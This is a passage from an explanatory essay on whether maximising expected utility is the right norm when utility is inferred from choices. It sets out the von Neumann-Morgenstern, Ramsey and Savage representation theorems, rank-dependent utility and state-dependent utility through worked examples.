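# Is Maximising Expected Utility the Right Norm When Utility Is Latent?

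## What does expected utility theory ask of an agent, and in what sense is utility latent?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Its rule is that an agent should take the option with the highest utility on average. The utility of an outcome is, roughly, a number for how much that outcome is worth to the agent. Economists use the theory to explain behaviour such as the demand for insurance, while philosophers mostly treat it as a theory of rationality, so that someone who breaks the rule has gone wrong in some way. Nobody has measured utility directly. Economists and psychologists infer it from people's choices, and what the rule amounts to depends on what they are inferring.

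A *preference* is a ranking of one option above another by an agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers and decision theorists think of it as a judgement that explains what the agent chooses, while the "revealed preference" approach popular among economists equates it with the choice itself or with a disposition to choose. A *lottery*, or gamble, is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. Where nobody has stated the probabilities, the agent's *credences*, her degrees of confidence, take their place. A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes in such a way that the numbers, together with the probabilities and a decision rule, reproduce her preferences. If option A yields outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its *expected utility* is

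EU(A) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Suppose that Ana's choices among gambles over sums from €0 to €100 fit the function u(x) = √x/10, which gives €0 a utility of 0 and €100 a utility of 1. Someone offers her a choice between €40 and a ticket that has a 60% chance of paying €100 and otherwise pays nothing. The expected utility of the ticket is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The utility of €40 is √40/10, or about 0.63, so she should take the €40, even though the ticket pays €60 on average. If the sure sum were €36, whose utility is exactly 0.6, the two options would be equally good for her.

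Expected utility theory needs utilities that do more than rank outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. She most prefers being dry with her hands free, then being dry with an umbrella, then being wet. If these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If they have utilities of 8, 4 and 2, taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4. Her ranking is the same in both cases, but she should take the umbrella in the first and leave it in the second. Anyone applying the rule therefore needs to know how far apart the outcomes are in utility, which is much harder to find out than their order.

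### From counting coins to private utilities

The difficulty did not exist at the start, because the first quantity anyone averaged was money. In 1654 the mathematicians Fermat and Pascal discussed how two gamblers should divide the stakes if they stop a game early (*Fermat and Pascal on Probability*). In Pascal's example, each has put in 32 pistoles, the first to win three rounds takes everything, and they stop when one has won two rounds and the other has won one. If they played another round, the leader would either win all 64 pistoles or be tied and entitled to his own 32 back. Pascal therefore gives him the 32 he is certain of and half of the other 32. His share is 48, the average of 64 and 32, and his opponent gets 16. The general rule is that a gamble is worth its average payout.

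The St Petersburg paradox, a game devised by Nicolas Bernoulli, is a problem for this rule. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, doubling with each further toss. Every possible length of the game adds half a ducat to the average payout, so the average is infinite. Yet Nicolas said that any reasonable man would gladly sell his place in the game for twenty ducats.

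In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738), his cousin Daniel Bernoulli still took an average, but of what the money is worth to the person rather than of the money itself. Suppose a very poor man finds a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Bernoulli thought the poor man might sensibly sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be unwise not to buy it at that price. The ticket is the same for both, so the difference must lie in what the money does for each of them, which Bernoulli called its utility. He supposed that a small gain brings utility in inverse proportion to what a person already owns, which makes utility a logarithmic function of wealth. Paul's place in the St Petersburg game is then worth about three ducats to him if he owns ten, and about six if he owns a thousand. Gabriel Cramer, a mathematician in Geneva, had reached a similar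 solution in 1728. He used a square root, as in Ana's function, instead of a logarithm, and valued the game at a little under three ducats.

Utility was still not very latent in Bernoulli's theory, because he calculated it from a person's wealth. One of his examples is a merchant in St Petersburg who is waiting for goods worth 10,000 roubles to arrive by sea. Five ships in a hundred sink on that route, and insurance costs 800 roubles. Bernoulli calculates that the merchant should insure if his other wealth is below about 5,043 roubles, and not otherwise. Anyone who had seen the merchant's accounts could have done the same calculation. Bernoulli recognised exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who needs another 2,000 ducats to buy his freedom and so values that sum more than a poorer man does. But he set such cases aside as rare and used the same utility curve for everyone.

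Theorists in the twentieth century stopped relying on a single utility curve for money. Two people of equal wealth may get quite different satisfaction from the same sum, and a curve for money doesn't help someone choose between careers or medical treatments. The revised rule was that each agent should maximise the expectation of her own utility function. But as Buchak observes in *Decision Theory*, people may have no introspective access to precise utilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern offered a way round this problem in 1944 by proving that an agent's preferences among lotteries, if they are orderly enough, fix a utility function for her. In 1954 Leonard Savage did the same for utilities and credences together. These results made the revised rule usable, but they also reversed Bernoulli's order of explanation, because theorists now derived utilities from preferences instead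 of using utilities to work out what to choose.

### Three senses of "latent"

The word "latent" comes from psychological testing. Levine, in *the metaphysics of latent variables in psychology*, describes latent variables as ones that researchers infer from data rather than observe directly. Psychologists infer intelligence, for example, from test answers, and they have long disagreed about what they are inferring. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that the models used in modern test theory can be interpreted consistently only if the variables are real. Peterson, in *Methodological empiricism*, describes the older operationalist view that a latent trait exists only through the equations that define it.

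People disagree about utility in much the same way. It may be a real quantity in Ana's mind, such as how strongly she wants each sum of money, which others can't see and must estimate from what she does. Or it may exist only as a summary of her choices, as an average of 1.8 children per family summarises a country's families without describing any one of them.

Utility can also be latent in a sense that has less to do with test theory, because Ana may not know her own utility function. This is possible on either account of what utility is. She might have definite strengths of desire that she cannot gauge by looking inward, or she might never have worked out which curve fits her choices.

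These differences change what the rule requires of Ana. Suppose she has always treated the 60% ticket as worth €36 and prefers more money to less. Today she is offered €40 or the ticket, and she chooses the ticket.

If her utilities are a real quantity that she can consult and others cannot, the rule is advice on how to pursue what she wants. She should compare how much she wants €40 with how much she wants €100, discounted for the risk of getting nothing, and choose whichever is greater. If the square-root curve describes her desires correctly, choosing the ticket is a mistake. But the curve may be wrong, since other people inferred it from her past behaviour. A friend watching her cannot directly tell whether she has made a mistake or the curve is wrong.

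If her utilities only summarise her choices, the problem is that her choices are inconsistent, not that the ticket falls short of some inner quantity. She has treated the ticket as equal to €36 and ranks €36 below €40, yet she now ranks the ticket above €40. The rule then requires only that she make her choices consistent. She could take the €40, or she could equally well keep the ticket and revise her view that it was worth only €36, in which case a different curve would describe her from then on.

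If Ana does not know her own utilities, she cannot directly follow the instruction to maximise their expectation. She could study her past choices as a stranger would, find the square-root utility function, and conclude that she should take the €40. More generally, Thoma argues in *Decision Theory* that the advice is useful only to agents who have intuitive access to their credences and strengths of desire. Somebody else could still use the rule to judge whether Ana chose well, because an agent can meet or miss a standard without being able to apply it.

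Buchak separates two readings of the rule. On the narrow reading, you should maximise the expectation of the utility function that you have. On the wide reading, there should be some utility function whose expectation you maximise. The narrow reading is useful only if Ana can have a utility function without maximising its expectation. This is straightforward if utilities are real and separate from her preferences. It is much less straightforward if they only summarise her choices, because no utility function can summarise choices that are inconsistent with each other.

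### The three views and their rival names

*Constructivism* is the view that utilities are only a way of describing a pattern of preferences. Savage presented his own theory in this spirit.

*Realism* is the view that utilities represent a psychological quantity that helps produce preferences and is not reducible to them. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill took this quantity to be pleasure and the absence of pain. As Thoma notes, this fits poorly with a theory of rational choice, because an agent who must maximise her own expected pleasure could never rationally give up some of it for another person. Modern realists usually take the quantity to be strength of desire, or how well the agent's desires are satisfied, which allows for such sacrifices because an agent can strongly desire someone else's happiness.

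*Functionalism* lies between the two. A functionalist holds that utility is psychologically real and that its role in producing preferences is part of what makes it utility. Utility can play this role even if a person's choices occasionally fail to match it. Buchak describes someone who generally carries an umbrella when rain is at least as likely as not, but who once leaves it at home when she is almost certain of rain. We still say that she minds getting wet much more than carrying the umbrella, and we treat the exception as a slip. A functionalist can treat Ana's ticket as a slip too, provided that most of her other choices fit the curve.

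Authors disagree on what to call these views, and some use the same word for different ones. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts a mentalistic interpretation, on which credences and utilities are psychologically real, with a behaviouristic one, on which they merely represent preferences. Buchak sorts the views by two separate questions, whether preferences define utility and whether utility is real. She also connects her terms with those of the philosophers Bengt Hansson, José Luis Bermúdez and Lyle Zynda. The table matches the labels to the three views defined above.

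| Label | What its user means by it | View it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviouristic (Okasha) | Utilities merely represent preferences | Constructivism |
| Mentalistic (Okasha) | Utilities are psychologically real | Realism or functionalism |
| Formalism (Hansson, Buchak); operationalism (Bermúdez) | "Utility" refers to no real entity | Constructivism |
| Constructivism (Buchak) | Preferences define utility, whether or not it is real | Constructivism or functionalism |
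| Psychological realism (Buchak); weak realism (Zynda) | Utility corresponds to something psychologically real | Realism or functionalism |
| Non-constructivist realism (Buchak); strong realism (Zynda) | We discover utility from preferences, which do not define it | Realism |

Writers can seem to disagree only because they use different labels. Okasha writes that philosophers typically hold the mentalistic interpretation and economists the behaviouristic one, while Buchak writes that constructivist views are now the most popular. Both can be right about philosophers, because a functionalist is a mentalist in Okasha's sense and a constructivist in Buchak's.

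A related dispute concerns preference rather than utility. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues for a behavioural interpretation of preference, even for theorists who aim to explain choices by the beliefs and desires of everyday psychology. Someone could reject that view, hold that preferences are mental judgements, and still think that utilities are only a convenient way to write those judgements as numbers. So an author who calls preference a mental state is not necessarily a realist about utility. The argument about utility is also unsettled. Moscati (2023), in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, includes whether the utility function corresponds to an actual mental entity among the issues that have followed the theory through its history, and finds no consensus on many of them.

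### Why the norm is in question

The rule looks hard to dispute if utility is what Bernoulli pictured, a benefit that everyone can calculate and of which more is better, but it is harder to defend if utilities are derived from choices. If Ana's utilities only summarise her choices, then she maximises expected utility whatever she does, as long as her choices are consistent, and it is unclear what the rule adds.

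If utilities are more than a way of representing preferences, inferring them from choices needs a defence. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that representing a bank machine as a tireless human teller does not make it one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, whose preferences are perfectly orderly, takes a blow to the head and wakes with the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences stay the same. He now wants Irene Adler to be in danger but still prefers the action that keeps her safe. A theorist who inferred his utilities from his preferences would assign him the utilities he had before the blow, and would be wrong about what he wants.

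Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not show that such a mind is impossible. Perhaps desires and preferences cannot differ that much, but that is a further claim about how they are connected.

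## How is a utility function recovered from choices?

Choices among sure things reveal only how a person ranks them. In *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, Dean describes someone who picks Jaffa Cakes over a Kit Kat and a Kit Kat over a packet of Lays. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 reproduce those choices, and so do utilities of 100,000, −1 and −2. Dean concludes that there is no point in testing whether the Kit Kat has twice the utility of the Lays, because the answer varies among the utility functions that fit the choices.

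Choices between gambles can reveal more about utility than a ranking of sure amounts. If Ana ranks €36 between €0 and €100, its utility could lie anywhere between theirs. If she is also indifferent between €36 and a 60% chance of €100, that seems to place its utility six tenths of the way up. But this assumes that she values gambles by their expected utility, so we need to know which preferences can be described that way. Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered this with a *representation theorem*, a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising the expectation of some utility function. As Dean explains, such theorems are useful for any model with a latent variable because they replace the unobservable part with conditions on the data, so we can test the model by testing those conditions.

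### The four axioms

Write A ≽ B if the agent likes A at least as much as B, A ≻ B if she likes A more, and A ∼ B if she is indifferent. Let pA + (1 − p)B stand for the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise, where A and B may themselves be lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern treat a lottery over lotteries as the same option as a single lottery with the same overall chances, so a 50% chance of winning a 60% ticket is simply a 30% ticket. Their axioms are:

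- *Completeness*: she can compare any two lotteries. For all A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- *Transitivity*: her comparisons form a consistent order. If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- *Continuity*: some mixture of a better and a worse lottery is exactly as good as one in between. If A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a probability p such that pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B.
- *Independence*: mixing two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, does not change which she prefers. For any C and any p greater than 0 and at most 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C.

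Continuity means that no outcome is so bad that she would refuse every gamble that might lead to it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory*, many people who think they would accept no risk of death for $10 would presumably still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped.

The proof relies mainly on independence. Ana prefers €40 to the 60% ticket. Suppose she now gets whichever of the two she picks if a coin lands heads, and €10 if it lands tails. Under independence she must still prefer the €40, since the €10 is the same whichever she picks.

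The "if and only if" in the independence axiom matters because, read only from left to right, the axiom allows preferences that no utility function fits. Suppose an agent cares only about having some chance of €100, however small. She is indifferent between all tickets that offer one, and prefers any of them to nothing. Her preferences obey the other three axioms and the left-to-right reading of independence. But a utility function would have to give a 50% ticket the same expected utility as a certain €100 while giving €0 less utility than €100, which is impossible. The two-way axiom excludes her because it requires anyone who is indifferent between a certain €100 and an even mixture of €100 and €0 to be indifferent between €100 and €0.

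Whether a rational agent must obey the axioms is a separate question from what follows if she does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences obey all four if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for all lotteries A and B,

A ≽ B if and only if EU(A) ≥ EU(B).

They also proved that u is almost unique. The expected value of another function u′ ranks gambles in the same order if and only if u′(x) = a·u(x) + b for some positive number a and some number b.

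### From the axioms to an average

The proof constructs the utility function from the agent's indifferences. Let *best* and *worst* be her most and least preferred outcomes, and suppose she prefers *best* to *worst*. (If she is indifferent between them, she is indifferent between everything, and a constant function represents her preferences.) Call a lottery between these two outcomes a reference ticket.

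She must prefer a reference ticket with a higher chance of *best*. For example, we can compare an 80% ticket with a 60% ticket across a hundred equally likely cases. In sixty cases both tickets yield *best*, and in twenty both yield *worst*. In the remaining twenty, the 80% ticket yields *best* and the 60% ticket yields *worst*. By independence, only those last twenty cases affect her preference, and in them the 80% ticket does better.

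By continuity, for any outcome x, there is a reference ticket such that she is indifferent between it and x. This ticket is unique, because she is never indifferent between two reference tickets with different chances. Let u(x) be the chance of *best* on that ticket. Then u(*best*) = 1, u(*worst*) = 0, and all other outcomes have utilities between 0 and 1.

Finally, take a lottery L that yields outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. By independence, we can replace each outcome with its reference ticket and L will be neither better nor worse for her. The only final prizes left are *best* and *worst*, and the overall chance of *best* is

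p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

This is the expected utility of L. So every lottery is as good for her as a reference ticket whose chance of *best* equals the lottery's expected utility. Since she prefers reference tickets with higher chances of *best*, she prefers lotteries with higher expected utilities.

The uniqueness clause needs only one more line. Suppose that the expectation of some other function u′ also reproduces her preferences. She is indifferent between x and its reference ticket, so

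u′(x) = u(x)·u′(*best*) + (1 − u(x))·u′(*worst*).

Rearranged, this is u′(x) = a·u(x) + b, where a is u′(*best*) − u′(*worst*) and b is u′(*worst*).

### Ana's utilities

For Ana, *worst* is €0 and *best* is €100, so u(€0) = 0 and u(€100) = 1. She is indifferent between €36 and a 60% chance of €100, which gives

u(€36) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

Similar questions give the utilities of other sums. She values €4 the same as a 20% ticket, €16 the same as a 40% ticket and €64 the same as an 80% ticket, so the utilities of these sums are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8.

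We can use these numbers to predict how she will value a gamble she has not yet considered. A coin toss between €64 and €16 has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, so it should be worth exactly €36 to her, although it pays €40 on average. If she insists it is worth €39, and her other answers were careful, she has violated one of the axioms.

A coin toss for €100 has an expected utility of 0.5, and none of the sums above has that utility. To predict what she would pay for the toss, we therefore need a curve through the points we measured. The curve √x/10 passes through all of them and reaches 0.5 at €25, so the toss should be worth €25 to her. This assumes that the curve is also right between those points, so if the prediction failed, the fault might lie with the curve and not with the axioms.

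It is hard to get such answers from real people. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) imagines offering a man who feels hot a swim, a shower or a glass of beer. If he takes the swim, we don't learn which of the other two he preferred, and we can't find out by asking him to choose again, because he would then be comparing a swim and a shower with a swim and a beer. W. Allen Wallis suggested a remedy to Savage. The man ranks all three, the experimenter draws two at random, and the man gets whichever of the two he ranked higher. He then does best by ranking them honestly, provided that his preference between two options doesn't depend on the chance that a different pair might have been drawn, a condition already close to the independence axiom.

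Even with this device, nobody could observe the complete ranking the theorem assumes, because just two prizes are enough to make infinitely many lotteries. In practice, a utility function is an extrapolation from a few choices to many that the agent never makes.

### When credences are unknown too

Von Neumann and Morgenstern start with known probabilities, which people rarely have when they make real choices. Suppose that Ana is indifferent between €36 and a ticket that pays €100 if it rains tomorrow. The utility of €36 is 0.6 if her credence in rain is 0.6, but 0.9 if her credence is 0.9, so this indifference alone cannot determine both her credence and her utility.

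In his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", Frank Ramsey found a way to separate utilities from credences. His main aim was to measure belief. He doubted that people could do this by introspection, because their firmest beliefs often come with practically no feeling. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley 2004) reconstructs his method, which first uses one special event to calibrate utilities, then works out credences.

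The event must be one that the agent does not care about in itself, which Ramsey called "ethically neutral". Bradley suggests a dust storm on Mars. Suppose that Ana would as soon have €100 if there is a storm and nothing otherwise as have €100 if there is no storm and nothing otherwise. If c is her credence in a storm, then

c·u(€100) + (1 − c)·u(€0) = c·u(€0) + (1 − c)·u(€100).

Since she prefers €100 to nothing, this can hold only if c is one half. We can work this out without knowing how much better €100 is than nothing. Anyone who has a bet on a storm cares whether it happens, so Bradley requires only that the storm make no difference to how good or bad other facts are.

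With an event E that she believes to degree one half, we can compare differences in utility. Suppose that she is indifferent between "A if E, otherwise D" and "B if E, otherwise C". The halves cancel, leaving u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), or

u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D).

We can now build a scale by repeated halving. Set u(€0) = 0 and u(€100) = 1 as before, and find the sum that Ana considers as good as a bet that pays €100 if there is a storm and nothing otherwise. That sum is €25, so u(€25) = 0.5. In the same way, the utility midpoint between €0 and €25 is €6.25, so u(€6.25) = 0.25, and the utility midpoint between €25 and €100 is €56.25, so u(€56.25) = 0.75. With further halving, we can approximate the utility of €36 as closely as we like.

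Credences come last. If she is indifferent between Z and "X if it rains, otherwise Y", and prefers X to Y, then

credence in rain = (u(Z) − u(Y)) / (u(X) − u(Y)).

Ana is indifferent between €36 and the ticket on rain, so her credence is (0.6 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 0.6. If she valued the ticket at only €9, her credence would be 0.3, but a bookmaker who went by the money alone would put it at 0.09. The price of a bet gives the credence directly only for someone like Alice in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (Neth 2019), for whom every extra cent is worth the same. Ramsey's formula also depends on the expected utility rule. Neth shows that if an agent gives extra weight to bad outcomes, the formula's result would reflect both her belief and her attitude to risk.

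Savage worked in the opposite order, from credences to utilities. His agent ranks *acts*, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. If she would rather stake a prize on rain than on snow, he infers that she considers rain more probable. This inference requires that her choice not depend on the prize, and that there be at least one prize she wants. He also assumes that she ranks outcomes the same way in every state. His *sure-thing principle* serves as his independence axiom. If two acts have the same outcome in some event, changing that shared outcome does not change her preference between them.

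To turn "more probable" into numbers, Savage needs a finely graded scale of events. Suppose that Ana considers all 1,024 possible sequences of ten coin tosses equally probable. She would rather bet €100 on rain than on any 614 of these sequences, but she would rather bet it on any 615 of them than on rain. Her credence in rain is then about 0.6. Savage could have assumed outright that the agent can divide the world into as many equally probable events as we like. He chose a logically stronger postulate that he found easier to accept. It requires that the agent can divide the world into events so improbable that adding any one of them to the less probable of two events would not reverse her ranking. These small events need not be equally probable.

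Savage then proves that the agent is indifferent between any two acts that give her the same chances of the same outcomes. A ticket with a 60% chance of winning is worth the same to her whether it depends on rain or on a pack of cards, so acts can take the place of lotteries. Savage can now prove independence, which von Neumann and Morgenstern had to assume, and from there he follows their method. In *Savage for dummies and experts*, Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020) consider this a detour. They derive credences and utilities more directly, from weaker assumptions that also allow some cases with only finitely many states. As in Savage's result, the agent's credences are unique, and her utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

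To achieve its generality, Savage's theory requires the agent to rank every assignment of outcomes to states, however odd. One example in the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* is an act that results in a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Nobody could perform this act, so nobody's choices could show where they rank it. Savage therefore derives utilities partly from preferences about acts the agent could never choose.

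### What the numbers mean

All these theorems belong to measurement theory, the study of how numbers can represent things that are not numbers. Diez's history of the subject traces it to two lines of research that came together in 1951. Helmholtz, Campbell and Hölder studied the axioms that let us map objects to numbers, while the psychologist S. S. Stevens and his school classified scales by the transformations they permit. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem involves both. It starts from an ordering of lotteries, assigns numbers to outcomes so that the lotteries' expected values reproduce the ordering, and specifies which changes to the numbers preserve this match. Bradley argues that Ramsey's method rests on Hölder's work, with differences in utility as the things to be ordered.

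The permitted changes determine the type of scale.

| Scale | Changes that leave the numbers equally good | Example | What we can meaningfully compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that preserve the order | Utilities of Dean's snacks | Which is greater |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number and adding any number | Temperature in Celsius; Ana's utilities | Also ratios of differences |
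| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Length | Also ratios of the quantities themselves |

A statement about measurements is *meaningful*, in the technical sense, if no permitted change of scale affects whether it is true. Calling 20°C twice as hot as 10°C is not meaningful, because the same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F.

Ana's utilities behave in the same way. On the scale from 0 to 1, €64 has a utility of 0.8 and €16 has a utility of 0.4, but the first is twice the second only because the scale gives €0 a utility of zero. If we multiply all her utilities by 10 and add 20, the two sums have utilities of 28 and 24, and all her preferences among lotteries stay the same. The original ratio therefore doesn't show that €64 is worth twice as much to her.

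Ratios of utility differences do not depend on the choice of scale. On the original scale, the step from €0 to €36 is 0.6 and the step from €36 to €100 is 0.4, so the lower step is one and a half times as large. On the new scale the three utilities are 20, 26 and 30, so the steps are 6 and 4 and the ratio is the same. The ratio reflects her preferences, because it equals the odds, 60 to 40, on the ticket that she considers as good as €36. It is a further question whether the ratio also compares how much she wants the two increases in money.

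The arbitrary zero and unit also prevent us from comparing utilities between people. If Ben's preferences among these lotteries are identical to Ana's, the same function fits both, but we cannot conclude that €100 means as much to him as to her. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* describes two people who rank their options identically, although one person's options range from living hell to a dream come true and the other's only from bad to quite bad.

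### What the theorem takes for granted

Ana said only that she was indifferent between the ticket and €36. We obtained the figure of 0.6 by assuming that a ticket's value to her is the probability-weighted average of the values of its prizes. The uniqueness clause does not remove this assumption, because it compares only functions whose *expectation* reproduces her preferences. A different function, combined with a rule other than averaging, might reproduce them equally well. The theorem fixes Ana's utilities given the expected utility rule, but does not prove that she follows the rule in her head or that she ought to.

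Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined utility as the thing whose expectations it is legitimate to calculate. Bradley stresses that Ramsey wanted to show how to measure belief if people maximise expected utility, and offered little to justify that rule. Ramsey thought the rule could not fit all the facts but was a useful approximation, particularly to people's self-conscious or professional decisions. If Ana started to violate independence, the theorem would imply that no utility function describes her choices as maximising expected utility. Showing that she had made a mistake would require a separate argument against violating independence.

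## Could other desires and another decision rule produce the same choices?

We gave €36 a utility of 0.6 on the assumption that Ana values gambles by averaging. But perhaps she wants every euro equally and turns down risky tickets out of caution. The utility of €36 would then be only 0.36 of the way from that of €0 to that of €100.

### Caution instead of a curved utility function

*Rank-dependent utility* theories describe this sort of caution with decision rules that weight an outcome by its rank among the possible outcomes as well as by its probability. The economist John Quiggin published an early version in 1982, and Buchak defends a later one as a rational way to choose.

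To apply the rule, list a gamble's outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. The agent is sure of getting at least x₁, so its utility counts in full. Each further improvement counts according to the chance of doing at least that well:

RDU(A) = u(x₁) + w(P₂)·(u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + … + w(Pₙ)·(u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)),

where Pⱼ is the probability of getting xⱼ or something better. The weighting function w rises continuously from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. If w(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. If w(p) is less than p for every probability between 0 and 1, the agent gives improvements less weight than their probability and is cautious.

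Suppose that Ana's utility for a sum x is x/100 and that w(p) = p². A 60% chance of €100 is then worth 0.6² × 1 = 0.36 to her, the same as €36. A ticket that offers a prize x with probability p, and otherwise nothing, has a rank-dependent value of p²x/100. Its expected utility under the square-root curve is p√x/10. The rank-dependent value is the square of the expected utility, and squaring doesn't change the order of positive numbers, so the two accounts rank all such tickets in the same way. The indifferences we used to find Ana's curve all involved tickets of this kind, so they fit a straight line with w(p) = p² just as well.

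The two accounts differ on a coin toss between €100 and €36. With the square-root curve and averaging, the toss has a value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, which is the utility of €64. With linear utility and squared weights, it has a value of 0.36 + 0.5² × (1 − 0.36) = 0.52, which is the utility of €52. If Ana has to choose between the toss and €58 for certain, the first account predicts that she takes the toss, and the second predicts that she takes the €58.

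The toss works as a test because it bears directly on the independence axiom. If we replace the €36 in it with a 60% ticket, which Ana likes equally well, she has an 80% chance of €100, which is worth €64 to her on both accounts. Under independence the replacement should make no difference, so the original toss should be worth €64 too. A rank-dependent Ana values the new gamble €12 more than the original toss, even though the toss guarantees her €36 and the new gamble might leave her with nothing. She does so because squaring shrinks a 50% chance much more than an 80% one.

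Neth notes that we can also measure a rank-dependent agent's utilities without knowing her weights, by a method similar to Ramsey's that uses gambles whose outcomes keep the same ranking. Suppose that Ana can have €16 if a coin lands heads and €4 if it lands tails. We ask what sum on heads would make up for getting nothing on tails, then repeat the question with her answer in place of the €16. Heads always pays more, so it has the same weight throughout, and she gives up the same €4 on tails each time. The steps between her answers must therefore be equal in utility, whatever the weight is. If she averages square-root utilities, she will say €36, then €64, then €100. If she has linear utility and squared weights, she will say €28, €40 and €52.

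Once we know the utilities, we can find the weights from the prices of simple tickets. Neth extends this to events whose probabilities nobody has stated. Neth's example is Bob, whose utility for money is linear but who would pay only 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if a coin lands heads. Ramsey's formula gives him a credence of 0.1 in heads. But Bob is equally willing to bet on tails, so he must think heads and tails equally probable, and 0.1 is the weight he gives to a probability of one half. Similarly, if he does not care which of a hundred raffle tickets he holds, he must think each has a 1% chance of winning. We can then find his credence in rain by asking how many raffle tickets he considers as good a bet as rain.

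### When money is worth more in the rain

Bob's indifference between betting on heads and betting on tails shows that he thinks them equally likely only if a dollar is worth as much to him after heads as after tails. This is hard to doubt for a coin, but many other events could plausibly change how much a dollar is worth to him.

Suppose that Ana would as soon win any given prize if it rains as win it if it stays dry. If her utilities are those of the square-root curve, u, whatever the weather, her credence in rain is one half. But her credence might be one quarter if money matters more to her on wet days, perhaps because she sells ice cream. Let every sum have twice its usual utility in rain and two thirds of it in dry weather. An act that pays x in rain and y otherwise then has the value

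¼ × 2u(x) + ¾ × ⅔u(y) = ½u(x) + ½u(y).

This holds for all x and y, so no bet on the weather can show which case describes Ana. Comparing rain with a coin does not help either, because she is indifferent between betting on rain and betting on heads in both cases. The higher utility of money in the rain exactly makes up for her lower credence in rain.

A utility function that depends in this way on the state of the world, as well as on the outcome, is *state-dependent*. Savage's axioms allow Ana to have one. They require her to rank outcomes in the same order in every state, which she does, since she prefers more money to less whatever the weather. But a euro need not be worth the same to her in every state. The credences we derive from Savage's theorem are unique only if we add the assumption that it is.

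Weakening the rationality axioms does not remove the difficulty. Neth (2025), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, proves a theorem for partly irrational people, who may violate independence, regard many options as incomparable, or even choose a gamble that gives them a lower chance of doing well and no compensating advantage. In an experiment that Neth cites, most subjects preferred a gamble with a 10% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $90 and an 85% chance of $96 to a gamble with a 5% chance of $12, a 5% chance of $14 and a 90% chance of $96. The first gamble is worse because it is less likely to pay at least $14, less likely to pay $96, and no more likely to pay at least $90.

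Neth's axioms constrain only bets that pay a better prize if some event happens and a worse one if it doesn't. The main requirements are that:

- the agent's ranking of events does not depend on which two prizes are at stake;
- she can compare all such bets with the same two prizes, and does so transitively;
- she likes the better prize for certain at least as much as a bet on it, and the bet at least as much as the worse prize for certain;
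- if she would rather bet on X than on Y, she would still rather do so when some third event, which excludes both, also wins her the prize.

Neth also requires that the agent prefer some outcome to another, and borrows Savage's assumption that she can divide the world finely. We can then split the world into n events that she considers equally probable, and find the largest number of them that, together, she considers no more probable than rain. As n grows, that number divided by n approaches her credence in rain.

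The theorem therefore gives a way to measure credence without assuming the expected utility rule. As Neth acknowledges, it does not measure utility, since bets with the same two prizes show only which prize the agent prefers. The ice-cream seller satisfies all of these axioms, but Neth's procedure would assign her a credence of one half in rain, when she thinks dry weather is three times as likely as rain.

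Finding a prize whose value is constant may not solve the problem, because we may be unable to tell from someone's preferences which prize that is. *State-Dependent Utilities* gives an example with two representations of the same preferences, each with utilities that do not depend on the state. The two representations differ over which acts count as constant. To construct a simple case, suppose that Alice values money linearly and that a foreign currency, the crown, will be worth €3 if it rains and €1 if it doesn't. Alice is indifferent between winning €3 if it rains and winning €3 if it stays dry, so if euros have a constant value for her, her credence in rain is one half. But she is then also indifferent between winning one crown if it rains and winning three crowns if it stays dry. If crowns have the constant value instead, the same choices imply that her credence in rain is three quarters.

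In *State-dependent utilities*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2016) propose a remedy that does not assume any prize has a constant value. They introduce hypothetical acts in which an auxiliary experiment determines both the prize and the state of nature. For example, we could ask Ana whether she would rather have €100 and rain or €100 and a dry day. If she sells ice cream and has the utilities above, she prefers the first, because money is worth more to her when it rains. If her utilities are the same in all weather, she is indifferent. These preferences could fix a unique state-dependent utility function, but we cannot observe them in Ana's choices, because nobody can let her choose the weather. Dropping the assumption of state-independence without some extra constraint of this kind leads to what *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* calls an "extreme underdetermination"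 of the agent's probabilities and utilities.

### Rewriting the rule

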